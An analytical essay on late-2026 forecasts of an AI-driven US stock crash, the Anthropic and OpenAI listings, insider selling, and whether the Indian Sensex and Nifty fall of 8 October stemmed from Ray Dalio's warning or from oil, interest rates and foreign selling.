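Panmure Liberum, a London investment bank, expected the S&P 500 to fall about 35% by the end of 2027, according to *אנליסטים מזהירים מפני קריסה קרובה בארה"ב* (מורי, 2026), an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes on 8 October. From its level that week, the index would drop to about 5,080. This would be its deepest fall since the 2008 crisis, slightly worse than the 34% drop at the start of the pandemic. *Albtraum-Trade* (2026), a German market report from the same day, gave the reasoning behind what is very probably the same forecast, though it put the fall at 36%. On this reasoning, the AI rally could end because of the same need for capital that had driven it so far. Each new data centre raises suppliers' sales and share prices but also requires outside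 money, and the sums grow until investors refuse to provide them.

*UK stocks are "best hiding place" as AI bubble nears burst* (Young, 2026) reported on 20 November that the bank's strategist Joachim Klement and his colleague Francisca Reis had moved to a "fully defensive position". Their signal was the S&P 500's fall below its average closing price over the previous 200 trading days. They recommended British shares such as GSK, AstraZeneca and Unilever, whose sales have little to do with AI.

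The signal is less convincing than the reasoning. The S&P 500 also fell below its 200-day average in March 2025, but was at a record by the end of June. On 27 November, a week after the press reported Klement and Reis's note, the index closed about 1.7% higher than on the day before the report. Their forecast runs until the end of 2027. On 4 December the index was 6.7% below its October record and would have to fall another 30% for the forecast to come true.

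Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard put the end of the bubble later, in early 2028, with a 30% fall in the S&P 500 and a 40% fall in technology shares. *AI崩盘终极推演*, by 董 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, summarised his 22 October note. Perkins listed six possible triggers and thought any one would be enough. The bubble could burst even if AI spending kept rising. If cloud companies spend $100 billion on chips one year, $150 billion the next and $160 billion the year after, chipmakers' sales growth drops from 50% to 7%, and investors who paid for 50% growth will want a lower share price.

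Perkins expected AI companies to sell about $700 billion of bonds in 2027, including $400 billion from hyperscalers. He also worried about debt that hardly appears in their accounts. Meta sold 80% of a $30 billion data centre project in Louisiana to the investment firm Blue Owl, and a joint company borrowed $27 billion. Meta promised to rent the building for 20 years, but the contract is split into five four-year leases, so only a small part of the commitment counts as Meta's debt. Perkins put such hidden obligations across the industry at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

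Another of his triggers was that many data centres were due to open at around the same time. A company starts subtracting a data centre's cost from its profits only when the building opens, so he thought reported profits could fall sharply within 12 months even if business didn't change.

Perkins and Klement agree on the cause and roughly on the size of the fall, but not on the date. Perkins expects the crash in 2028, while Panmure Liberum forecasts it earlier.

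### Large new listings

Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed to go public by August, and large share sales can draw money out of existing shares. The two companies' plans then diverged.

Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each. They began trading on 19 November at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. They closed at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX. Including SpaceX's extra shares brings its total to $86 billion and puts Anthropic second.

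At first sight, Paul Kedrosky was right that other shares would fall again when Anthropic listed. The S&P 500 fell 2%, its sixth loss in a row, and more than 90% of its shares went down, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026).

The amounts suggest that the IPO was at most part of the reason. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021) that moving $1 into or out of the stock market changes its total value by about $5. If buyers of Anthropic's shares sold $81 billion of other shares to pay for them, the market would have lost about $400 billion in value. The S&P 500 was worth roughly $60 trillion, so a 2% fall removed about $1.2 trillion, three times as much. The losing streak had also begun a week before the listing, although some buyers may have started raising cash by then.

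Buyers paid more than the asking price for Anthropic's shares in one of the worst weeks of the year, which counts against a different fear, that SpaceX's poor record would scare them away from the next big IPO. But Choe (2026) reported in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* that by 24 November Anthropic was among the shares pulling the market down while much of Wall Street rose.

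In September, OpenAI ruled out an IPO in 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed to the risks of AI, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Estrada (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that Altman told Fortune the company would not rush. By 1 December, the IPO was expected in the first half of 2027.

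Delaying OpenAI's IPO postpones the supply of new shares, which by itself makes a fall less likely in the meantime. OpenAI's private fundraising is more worrying. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later lowered this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors had shown less interest than it hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Investors were still willing to value OpenAI at 25 times its yearly revenue, but they were becoming more cautious just as its sales stopped growing.

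Companies that are already public can also add to the supply of shares, with much less publicity. Alphabet and Oracle together raised almost $70 billion by selling new shares, nearly as much as Anthropic's record sale.

### Selling by insiders

The Business Index newsletter had pictured "paper billionaires" queuing to cash out. News of executives selling shares is often a warning sign. Insiders know their companies best, so it seems natural that they would sell before a fall.

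Most of these sales are weak evidence of what an executive thinks on the day. In the United States, executives often sell under a plan that fixes the dates, amounts or prices in advance, which helps protect them from accusations of trading on secret information. Since 2023, directors and senior officers have had to wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and the first sale. An executive who sold under such a plan on 7 October, the day of Dalio's speech, must have adopted it by 9 July.

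Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, adopted a plan in March 2025 to sell up to six million of his shares in the company. The sales began in June at about $144 a share, and the stock ended the year at about $186, so anyone who sold in June because Huang was selling missed a rise of nearly 30%.

Executives also receive much of their pay in shares, and sell to pay taxes, buy houses or avoid keeping all their savings in one company. The only real reason for them to buy is that they expect the price to rise. Josef Lakonishok and Inmoo Lee found in *Are Insider Trades Informative?* (2001) that insiders' purchases helped to predict returns but their sales did not.

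Alan Jagolinzer's *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009) found that insiders' planned sales tended to come before weak performance, which suggests that some executives adopted plans when they already expected trouble. The waiting period between adopting a plan and the first sale makes it harder to profit from such plans. A sudden increase in unplanned sales at several AI companies at once, especially by founders who had rarely sold, would be better evidence that insiders expect trouble.

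A company's decision to sell its own shares may be more revealing. Alphabet switched from buying back its shares to issuing nearly $50 billion of them. Its directors were evidently content with the price, though they may simply have needed the money for data centres.

### The case against a bubble

Some analysts saw the falls as ordinary setbacks. Christian Stocker of the Italian bank UniCredit blamed an earlier sell-off on profit-taking and higher rates, "not a fundamental break", according to *Should we fear an AI bubble bust?*. Goldman Sachs had said in August that technology did not appear to be in a valuation bubble. Even Dalio explained on 8 October why shares had withstood rising rates: "there's enough earnings growth and there's enough expected return."

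The Bank of England was more worried. In July its governor, Andrew Bailey, said the risk of a sharp correction remained high, and that one measure of company earnings relative to share prices had fallen to levels last seen in the dot-com bubble. The measure uses average earnings over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation.

The two sides can disagree even about the same company. If its annual profit has grown steadily from $1 to $10 a share over ten years, the average is $5.50. At a share price of $200, that average is a return of 2.75%, which looks alarmingly low, but the latest profit is a return of 5%. The average is the better guide if the boom has raised profits only temporarily, and the latest profit is better if profits will stay at that level. Even if they do, 5% was no more than a ten-year government bond paid in early December.

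Economists at London Business School and Cambridge analysed 170 years of financial journalism and put the chance that AI shares were in a bubble in September at up to 97%, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026). That was the top of a range, and their other statistical methods gave different results. A method that relies on newspapers also measures how people write about a boom, which is not quite the same as whether prices are too high.

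Much of the profit of suppliers such as Nvidia, which provides the optimists' best figures, comes from the companies in the table above that are running short of cash. Sales to customers outside the AI industry would be stronger evidence. Perkins estimated that AI companies would need yearly revenue of $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion by 2030 to justify their spending, about 14 times what they earned in 2026, so revenue would have to nearly double every year. He also estimated that 1% of customers provided about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and that most of those customers were loss-making AI start-ups funded by investors.

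## Why did the Sensex and Nifty fall in the same week?

Both Indian indexes ended the week of Dalio's warning slightly higher. They rose on Monday and Tuesday, fell on Wednesday 7 October, fell much further on Thursday and rebounded on Friday. Indian reporters mostly blamed expensive oil, higher interest rates and selling by foreign funds, as they had since before Dalio spoke.

### Six trading days

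| Date | Sensex close | Change | Nifty close | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 1 October | 71,909.70 | −0.79% | 22,421.95 | −0.88% |
| Monday 5 October | 72,382.47 | +0.66% | 22,555.75 | +0.60% |
| Tuesday 6 October | 73,067.81 | +0.95% | 22,776.10 | +0.98% |
| Wednesday 7 October | 72,638.70 | −0.59% | 22,603.05 | −0.76% |
| Thursday 8 October | 71,593.24 | −1.44% | 22,231.80 | −1.64% |
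| Friday 9 October | about 72,472 | +1.23% | about 22,520 | +1.30% |

The market was already weak on 1 October, when the day's loss completed the Nifty's eighth losing week in a row, its first such run since 2001, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Sensex 571 प्वाइंट्स कमजोर* (2026). IANS's *Markets extend weekly losing streak as FII selling, global risks weigh* (2026) reported that the Sensex and the Nifty each lost about 3% in the eighth week alone. The exchanges then closed for a long weekend because Friday was Gandhi's birthday.

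On Monday share prices rose around the world as investors began to think the Federal Reserve might not need to raise US rates faster, according to Prokerala's *Sensex snaps 4-day losing streak, rises 473 points as global equities advance* (2026). On Wednesday India's central bank raised its interest rate. Shares fell sharply during the session but recovered much of the loss after the announcement, according to The New Indian Express's *RBI rate hike shakes Indian markets* (2026).

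The Sensex lost 1,045 points on Thursday. It regained 879 of them on Friday, when oil prices eased and a good quarterly result lifted IT shares, according to Prokerala's *Sensex, Nifty snap eight-week losing streak as crude subsides* (2026). Over the week, the Sensex gained 0.78% and the Nifty 0.44%.

Business Today's *Sensex, Nifty fail to sustain recovery as intraday gains fade* (2026) reported that the Sensex closed at 72,480 on 30 September. After six eventful days it was only about eight points lower, and by 13 October it was above its level before Thursday's fall.

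### Why did reporters give different figures?

Press reports give at least four figures for the Sensex's fall on 8 October because they used prices from different times of day. The index was down 863 points at 12.44 pm (Yadav, 2026, *Sensex Crashes 863 Points, Nifty Slips Below 22,300*), 1,147 at 2.30 pm (Jagran, 2026, *Stock Market Crash*) and 1,230 at 3.08 pm (Yadav, 2026, *Sensex Crashes 1,230 Points, ₹10.42 Lakh Crore Wiped Out*). Prices then recovered a little, and the index closed 1,045 points down (Bhardwaj, 2026, *Market bloodbath*).

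All four figures were right for their time of day. At its lowest point, 71,327.75, the Sensex was 1,311 points below Wednesday's close.

The 1,280-point fall reported for 1 October also has a different starting point. Business Standard's *Market crash* (2026) counted from that day's high of 72,573 to its low of 71,293. Measured from the previous day's close, the usual starting point, the Sensex was down about 1,187 points at its low and 571 at the end of the day. A photo caption in the same article gave the day's fall as 1,045 points, which was coincidentally also the closing loss a week later.

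Headlines about a low for the year also need careful reading, because they may apply to only one of the indexes. On 8 October the Nifty touched 22,179.90, just below its April low of 22,183. The Sensex did not set a new low that day, because it had been about 35 points lower on 1 October.

### How big was the fall?

The higher an index is, the larger a given percentage fall looks in points. The Sensex's loss of 1,045 points was 1.44% of Wednesday's close of 72,639. In early 2019, when the index stood near 36,000, the same loss in points would have been 2.9%.

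Three months earlier, on 8 July, the Sensex lost 1,677 points, or 2.15%, and the Nifty 2.12%, according to The Week's *Why did the stock market crash today?* (2026). President Trump had announced the end of an interim agreement with Iran, and oil prices jumped. The Sensex also fell about 1.5% on 28 September, according to Chennamkulath (2026), in *Weekly Review*. The fall after Dalio's speech was about two thirds as large as the July fall, and probably smaller than the one on 28 September, which came within the same fortnight.

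The loss in rupees sounds much worse. Yadav's afternoon report put it at 10.42 lakh crore (10.42 trillion) rupees, or about $108 billion. This is a paper loss, the fall since the day before in the total market value of all companies listed on the BSE. Each company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares.

The listed companies were worth 472.35 lakh crore rupees on Wednesday, so the loss was 2.2%. Yadav published the figure at 3.22 pm, when prices were still close to the day's low, and other outlets later printed it beside the closing fall of 1,045 points. After the close, Moneycontrol Hindi's *₹11 लाख करोड़ स्वाहा* (2026) put the loss at more than 11 lakh crore rupees, or 2.3%.

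Either way, the whole market lost more than the Sensex, so companies outside the index must have fallen further. If the 30 Sensex companies make up 40% of the market's value and fell 1.44%, the others must have lost about 2.7% on average for the total to drop 2.2%. Most of these others are smaller companies, but some are large, such as Adani Green Energy, which was down nearly 9% that afternoon.

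Foreign funds in India mainly own large companies. A steeper fall among small ones therefore suggests that Indian investors were selling too.

The rupee totals are rough, however. On Friday the Sensex recovered 84% of Thursday's loss, but Moneycontrol Hindi's *Stock Market Rally* (2026) put investors' gains that day at only about 3 lakh crore rupees, less than a third of their reported loss. Losses at smaller companies can't easily explain the gap, because the Nifty's indexes of medium-sized and small companies both ended the week slightly higher. Either one of the totals is wrong, or the lasting losses were at companies too small for those indexes.

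### Oil

Brent crude, the main international oil price, rose 4% on Thursday to more than $104 a barrel. Attacks on ships near the Gulf had made traders worry about supplies through the Strait of Hormuz.

India imports nearly 90% of its crude oil. If it imports 5 million barrels a day, a rise of $10 a barrel costs the country about $18 billion a year. Airlines and makers of paint and chemicals pay more for fuel and materials, so their profits shrink. More expensive fuel also raises inflation, which makes higher interest rates more likely.

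The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, assumed in its October forecasts that Brent would cost $95 from October to March. It estimated that a price 10% higher would add about half a percentage point to inflation and take about 0.15 points off economic growth, according to *A Pragmatic Hike With a Hawkish Tail* (Piplani, 2026). At $104, oil was 9.5% above the assumption, so the effects would be nearly that large if the price stayed there.

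Oil had been more expensive earlier in the year. The mix of crude that India buys averaged about $110 in April and May, according to BasisPoint Insight's *RBI MPC raises India FY27 CPI inflation forecast to 5.1% from 4.6%*. In April, both indexes also fell to what were then their lows for the year, which fits the idea that Indian shares do badly when oil is expensive.

Of the causes reporters named, oil best explains why shares fell on Thursday in particular. Its price jumped that day, and shares recovered when it eased on Friday. Cheaper crude had also helped shares on Monday, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sensex Jumps 706 Points, Nifty Gains 187 Points As Markets Rebound* (2026). The July fall also followed a jump in oil. The match is not perfect, since shares also fell on 1 October, when Brent was hovering around $99 rather than jumping.

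### Indian interest rates

On 7 October the RBI raised its repo rate, the rate at which it lends to banks, from 5.25% to 5.5%. *RBI Hikes Repo Rate to 5.5%, Raises FY27 Retail Inflation Forecast* (Malik, 2026) reports that the vote was unanimous. The bank also raised its inflation forecast for the year to March 2027 from 5% to 5.2%, and changed its description of its policy from neutral to "calibrated tightening".

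A higher repo rate makes loans more expensive for companies and for people buying homes and cars. It also lowers the present value of future profits, in India as in the United States.

Piplani, chief economist at the Indian financial firm Motilal Oswal, wrote that markets had priced in the rise well before the meeting and that the real signal was the change of policy stance. The RBI also had good news, raising its forecast for economic growth from 6.7% to 7.1%. Investors knew all this for most of Wednesday's session, when the Sensex lost only 0.59%.

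Investors may have needed longer to work out what the new stance meant. After the announcement, the yield on ten-year Indian government bonds rose by 0.07 percentage points to 7.27%, and traders came to expect about one more percentage point of rate rises within a year. If buyers of Indian shares require a return four percentage points above the growth they expect, raising that required return by 0.07 points lowers the value of a share by about 1.7%. The Sensex lost 2% over Wednesday and Thursday, so higher Indian yields could in principle account for most of the fall, but that wouldn't explain why the larger part of it came a day late.

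### Bond yields abroad

With the ten-year US yield near its peak, Indian government bonds paid only about two percentage points more than US ones. If the rupee loses 2% against the dollar in a year, an American who buys the Indian bond earns no more than on the US bond. Indian shares are riskier than either bond, so their prices have to fall before they look attractive again.

This helps explain two months of weak Indian shares more than a single day's move. The Sensex rose by 0.66% on the Monday, when the US yield peaked.

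### Foreign selling and the rupee

In September, foreign institutional investors reportedly sold about 44,000 crore rupees ($4.6 billion) more in Indian shares than they bought, an average of roughly 2,100 crore per trading day. On 7 October they sold more than 6,100 crore, about three times that average.

Every share sold had a buyer, so prices had to fall only far enough to attract buyers. Gabaix and Koijen's five-to-one estimate for the United States gives a rough idea of how far that is. If the ratio holds for India, sales of 6,100 crore would lower the market's value by about 30,000 crore, or 3% of the reported loss on 8 October. Even if foreign funds sold several times as much that day, their sales alone would not explain most of the fall.

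Chokkalingam, founder of the research firm Equinomics, told Business Standard on 1 October that the many IPOs by Indian companies had drained so much money from the market that sellers could not find enough buyers. Dalio makes the same argument, but about new AI shares.

The rupee weakened from about 96.30 per dollar on Monday to 96.80 after the RBI's decision, close to a five-month low. When shares and the currency fall together, foreign investors lose money on both. A fund with $100 in the Sensex at Tuesday's close had lost $2 to falling share prices by Thursday's close, and about 50 cents more to the weaker rupee. Funds that sell their shares and take the money home weaken the rupee further because they exchange rupees for dollars.

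The RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, was calmer about the flow of money in and out of the country. In Business Standard's *RBI MPC meet* (2026), he called the pressure on India's current account, which includes its trade with other countries, temporary. He also pointed to $135 billion that Indians abroad had placed in foreign-currency deposits.

### Which causes did each outlet list?

The press gave the same explanations well before Dalio's speech. On 29 September, Business Standard's *Sensex, Nifty extend losses amid F&O expiry volatility, oil price pressure* (2026) attributed the losses to the Iran war, oil prices, US yields, foreign selling and the rupee. Two days later, IANS's *Sensex sheds 571 points, Nifty slips below 22,450* (2026) cited energy prices, bond yields and possible rate rises. Business Today's *Stock market sell off* (2026) gave a similar list on 2 October.

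After the market closed on 8 October, Yadav (2026) gave five causes in *Stock Market Crash* and thought that several together had brought the market down. The table shows the main causes that each outlet gave in its headline, summary or list of reasons. "Rate rises" includes rises that investors only feared.

| Outlet or author | Oil | Rate rises | Bond yields | Foreign selling | Rupee | AI or Dalio |
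|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Standard, 29 September | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| IANS, 1 October | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Business Standard, 1 October | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Business Today, 2 October | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Yadav, 8 October, 12.54 pm | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | Technology companies' debt |
| Jagran, 8 October, 2.32 pm | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
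| Yadav, 8 October, 3.22 pm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Bhardwaj, 8 October, 4.58 pm | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Yadav, 8 October, 5.30 pm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

None of these lists included Dalio or an AI bubble. Yadav came closest at midday, writing that large technology companies' plans to borrow billions of dollars had added to investors' worries. Yadav may have been thinking of SpaceX, whose plan to borrow $40 billion had been reported the day before. But Yadav left technology debt out of both later lists that day.

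Such lists are fairly weak evidence of what moved prices. Reporters write them within hours, often from the comments of a few analysts. Causes that barely change from day to day also can't explain why the Sensex rose on Tuesday and fell on Thursday. The lists do show that people who followed the Indian market closely had an explanation that didn't involve AI, although other Indian articles mentioned the fall and Dalio's warning together.

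## Was there good reason to link the Indian fall to Dalio's warning?

Dalio's warning probably did not cause the Indian fall. Indian shares had been weak for weeks before he spoke, and US AI shares barely moved in the one trading session between his speech and the Sensex's big loss on Thursday 8 October. There is better support for the milder claim that the same worries about oil and interest rates hurt both AI shares and Indian ones. Some Indian analysts even expected a weaker AI boom to help their market, and that is largely what happened in November.

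### What did the Indian articles claim?

Business Today's *Ray Dalio warns AI bubble could burst* (2026) made the most direct link. Its full headline continued with "what Indian stock investors should know". The magazine published it at 2.55 pm on 8 October, when the Sensex was already down by more than 1,100 points, so the article itself can't have started the fall.

The article's summary cites the Indian brokerage Systematix, which said that investors were reassessing companies' earnings, and the prices worth paying for them, at a time of high inflation. In the magazine's paraphrase, this was "not a passing dip in sentiment". Dalio's speech contained no new figures about Indian profits or inflation, so any effect it had on Indian prices would have come mainly through sentiment, the explanation Systematix rejected. Even so, a reader who saw the article's headline in the middle of a sell-off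 might easily have concluded that the warning had caused it.

The article also seems to have given Indian investors a reason to welcome Dalio's forecast. The file name of its picture, apparently taken from a caption, refers to capital moving to emerging markets if the "AI trade" (the popular bet on AI companies and their suppliers) cools. Anyone who found this argument convincing on 8 October had a reason to buy Indian shares.

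Business Today therefore put the warning and the fall side by side without clearly claiming that one caused the other. It had also written about Dalio and India together in *Ray Dalio says markets are in a bubble* (2025), published two days after his CNBC interview. The headline called India a possible "twist no one is ready for". Publications often explain what foreign news means for local readers, whether or not it moved the local market.

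Other outlets treated the two subjects separately. IANS covered Dalio's speech on Wednesday, but its *Nifty touches fresh 52-week low, Sensex tanks 1,045 points over global jitters* (2026) attributed Thursday's fall to oil, tight money and foreign selling. The headline and summary of Moneycontrol Hindi's report that day mentioned neither Dalio nor AI. Yadav's midday remark about technology companies' debt came closest to a causal claim.

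### Most of the decline came first

On 8 September, a month before Dalio's speech, Khan (2026) blamed oil prices and bond yields for the pressure on Indian shares in *Market’s two-year slump deepens, analysts see room for recovery*. By 29 September the Nifty had dropped to 22,650, a six-month low, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Nifty छह महीनों के निचले स्तर पर* (2026). The Sensex touched its lowest point of the year during trading on 1 October, six days before Dalio spoke. Its close on 8 October was lower than its close on 1 October, but its lowest point that day was still slightly above the 1 October low.

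The timing of Thursday's further fall suggests that the warning didn't cause it. Indian traders could read about the warning from around noon on Wednesday, so if it had frightened them, prices should have been lower when trading began on Thursday. But the Sensex opened at 72,668, about 30 points above Wednesday's close, according to the headline of an opening report linked in Yadav's article. The index fell later in the day, while oil prices were rising.

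Foreign investors might have needed longer to react, and some would have watched New York first. There was only one US session between the speech and the Indian fall, because New York opens at 7 pm Indian time in October, three and a half hours after Mumbai closes. The S&P 500 lost 0.2% in that session, a day after its record. If Dalio had caused all of that loss and Indian shares had fallen by the same percentage, the Sensex would have dropped by about 145 points, or 14% of its actual loss.

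### Which Indian shares fell?

A scare about AI should have hurt the companies most closely tied to technology spending. On 8 October the worst BSE sector indexes were power, down 3.5%, and utilities and metals, each down more than 3%, according to The Pioneer's *Sensex drops 1,045 points in broad Indian market sell-off* (2026). ITC, which sells cigarettes and packaged food, fell the most in the Sensex, followed by InterGlobe, which runs the airline IndiGo and buys a lot of fuel.

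Only three of the Sensex's 30 companies gained, and two of them, Infosys and Tech Mahindra, were IT exporters. Both write and maintain software for foreign clients, many of them American. Investors who expected an American technology crash would have had good reason to sell their shares in these companies.

This evidence isn't decisive, because investors have also worried that AI will do much of the programming that Indian IT companies sell, so doubts about AI might raise their share prices. But IT was also the best-performing sector when Indian shares fell on 1 October, before the warning, as IANS reported that afternoon. Its strength on 8 October therefore doesn't need an explanation involving Dalio.

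The Adani group's fall is more plausibly linked to AI. Adani Enterprises, which fell about 8% that afternoon, owns half of a data-centre company working with Google on a large AI site in southern India. But the group's ports, power and electricity transmission companies also fell 4% to 6%, so investors were probably selling shares across the group rather than reacting to its data-centre business.

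The BSE's indexes of selected small and medium-sized companies also lost more than 2.5% each, and 3,426 shares fell on the exchange while 1,003 rose. Vinod Nair of the brokerage Geojit told The Pioneer that the central bank's new stance had hurt sectors sensitive to interest rates, and property shares did lose 3%. Most of these companies have little to do with AI but are exposed to Indian borrowing costs and energy prices.

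### AI shares in Korea and Taiwan

South Korea is a better test than India of whether Dalio's speech alarmed investors in Asia, because two makers of memory chips for AI computers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, dominate its main share index, the Kospi. Korean shares fell on both 7 and 8 October, by more than Indian shares did.

| Date | Sensex | Kospi | Reasons in Korean reports |
|---|---|---|---|
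| 1 October | −0.79% | almost +2% | Institutions buying chip shares |
| 6 October | +0.95% | Lower | Bond yields at their highest in decades |
| 7 October | −0.59% | −1.98% | Foreign selling, caution before Samsung's results |
| 8 October | −1.44% | −2.62% | Oil and inflation, selling after Samsung's results |

The Korean losses began on 6 October, the day before Dalio spoke. The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares end lower on tech losses amid rising bond yields* (2026) reported that technology shares led the fall that day. On 7 October the Korean market closed only about an hour and a quarter after the first report from Singapore. Park's *Seoul stocks fall as foreign profit-taking, Samsung earnings caution weigh* (2026) described foreign investors selling shares of all kinds before Samsung announced its quarterly profit.

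Samsung made a profit of 107 trillion won ($80 billion) in the quarter, more than analysts had expected, but its shares fell by 2.4% on 8 October. Lee Kyoung-min of Daishin Securities said investors had hoped the results would change market sentiment and were discouraged when Samsung's own shares fell, according to 윤 (2026), in *외인·기관 '4조' 던진 코스피, 6600선 붕괴*. Lee also mentioned interest rates, oil prices and nervousness before a public holiday.

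When shares fall on good news, buyers may have run out, which would fit Dalio's general argument. But that day's prices don't suggest that investors were abandoning AI. Samsung and SK hynix both fell slightly less than the Kospi, while the defence company Hanwha Aerospace lost 8.3%, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul shares down for 3rd day amid inflation worries* (2026). Several smaller suppliers to chipmakers gained, including Jusung Engineering, which rose 8%.

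Korea's fall may have contributed to India's. Trading in Seoul ends at noon Indian time, so investors in Mumbai could already see the full Korean loss when the Sensex was down 863 points at 12.44 pm. Yadav listed weak Asian markets among the day's pressures. If trouble in AI shares reached India that day, it most plausibly did so through Korea, but the Korean losing streak had begun before the warning.

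After that week the two markets moved in opposite directions. The Sensex was back above its Wednesday level by 13 October. The Kospi kept falling, and Jun (2026) reports in *KOSPI falls for 6th session, barely holds above 6,000* that it closed at 6,009 on 14 October, its sixth loss in a row. That was 9% lower than on the 8th. By then, the reported causes included doubts about OpenAI's revenue and competition from Chinese chipmakers.

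Over the whole of October, the Nifty rose 1.9% and the Sensex 2.7%, while shares fell 16.2% in Korea and 5.7% in Taiwan, two markets that depend heavily on AI chips, according to Prokerala's *India likely to benefit from slowdown in AI investment cycle* (2026). So if Dalio's warning hurt any market that month, it was much more likely Korea's than India's.

### Could rising bond yields have hurt both?

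Higher bond yields make AI data centres more expensive to finance and Indian shares less attractive to foreign funds. Dalio named higher rates as a trigger for the bubble bursting, and several Indian outlets blamed them for the fall in Indian shares. If higher rates were the common factor, the articles that linked the two stories had a reasonable basis, although Dalio's speech did not itself cause the fall.

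Systematix's view fits this reading fairly well, since high inflation makes higher interest rates more likely.

The formula for share prices given earlier implies that rising bond yields should hurt AI shares more than most Indian ones, which can be checked. If an AI share's required return is three percentage points above its growth rate and an Indian bank share's is six points above, a rise of 0.1 points in yields everywhere would reduce the AI share's value by about 3.2% and the bank share's by about 1.6%.

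On 7 October the opposite happened in the United States, where the Nasdaq 100 fell about a third as much as the index of small companies. Korea's fall on 6 October fits better, because technology shares led the losses and reporters blamed yields. Two days later, though, the yield on three-year Korean government bonds rose only 0.022 percentage points. Even with a gap of three percentage points, that rise would lower a share's value by 0.7%, and the Kospi fell almost four times as much.

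The dates also make it doubtful that bond yields were driving both markets day by day, since the markets should then have moved together more often. The US ten-year yield peaked on Monday 5 October, but the Sensex rose that day and the next, and the S&P 500 closed at a record on Tuesday. On 1 October Indian reporters blamed energy prices and bond yields for the day's losses, yet Korean chip shares rose strongly, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul stocks rise nearly 2% to end 3-day losing streak* (2026).

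Oil is a stronger common cause for 8 October in particular. India and South Korea both import most of their oil, the price jumped that day, and reporters in both countries mentioned it. The oil price has much less to do with AI shares in New York, because the United States produces more oil than any other country.

Yields probably hurt both AI and Indian shares over the autumn, but they explain the general weakness better than they explain why shares fell on that particular Thursday.

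### How well can reporters explain a market fall?

All of these explanations, including oil, rely partly on what journalists wrote within hours of the fall. Economists have found that news of any kind explains less of the change in share prices than most market reports imply.

In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1989), David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers first tested how much economic news explained the variation in US stock returns since 1926. For figures such as inflation, interest rates and industrial production, they estimated what investors could have predicted from past data and treated the rest as news. This news explained no more than about a third of the variation.

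The economists then looked for big events that such figures might not reflect. They chose 49 of the most important political and world events between 1941 and 1987, including the attack on Pearl Harbor, after which the S&P index fell by 4.4%. On average, the index moved by about 1.5% on the days of these events, compared with 0.6% on an ordinary day.

The Sensex's fall on 8 October was almost exactly that size. The comparison is rough, because that figure comes from a different country and an earlier period. Still, attributing the whole fall to Dalio's speech means treating the speech as equal to a typical event on a list that includes wars and the deaths of presidents.

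Cutler, Poterba and Summers started with the 50 largest daily moves in US shares since the Second World War and looked up the explanations in the next day's New York Times. Some moves had an obvious cause, such as President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, but many did not. When shares fell 6.7% on 3 September 1946, for example, the newspaper reported "no basic reason for the assault on prices".

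Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and Marco Sammon used a much larger collection of newspaper articles in *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (2021). People working for them read next-day accounts of about 6,200 large daily moves in 16 national markets. They recorded the cause each article gave, how clearly the journalist identified that cause, and where the news came from. In the United States a move had to be at least 2.5% to count, so a fall the size of India's on 8 October would not have been included.

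They found that leading newspapers outside the United States attributed about a third of the jumps in their home markets to news from or about America. An Indian magazine that looks to an American investor for clues is following this common practice. It is often sensible, since US news does affect other markets, but a writer can usually find an American explanation whether or not it is right.

The economists also found that markets were calmer after jumps with a clear cause. The cause of the fall on 8 October was unclear. Most Indian outlets gave three or more causes, and their lists differed. Together with the doubts raised by Cutler and his colleagues, this suggests that nobody can account for every point of the fall, and that the unexplained part is not evidence that Dalio's warning or any other proposed cause was responsible.

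### 20 November, when AI shares did matter

Six weeks later Indian shares fell, and AI was one of the reported reasons. The S&P 500 had lost 2% overnight, on the first day of trading in Anthropic's shares. In *Sensex sinks 463 points in early trade and Nifty falls below 25,400*, Bhardwaj (2026) blamed the fall on weak global markets, a slide in AI shares, and investors taking profits after a rally in India.

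| | 8 October | 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 in the previous session | −0.2% | −2% |
| Start of trading in Mumbai | Sensex up about 30 points | Nifty down about 170 points by 9.17 am |
| Indian fall | Nifty −1.64% at the close | Nifty −0.66% at 9.17 am |
| AI in the main reported causes? | No | Yes |

The Indian market opens at 9.15 am, so on 20 November it had fallen within two minutes, as one would expect when bad news arrives from New York overnight. On 8 October, however, it opened calmly and fell later.

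The sizes of the losses are just as different. On 20 November the Nifty's early loss was about a third of the S&P 500's. At that ratio, the small US loss on 7 October would have taken about 50 points off the Sensex the next day, but the index fell 1,045. One morning is too little evidence to establish the ratio, but it would have to be more than 20 times higher for the warning's effect on US shares to explain the Indian fall.

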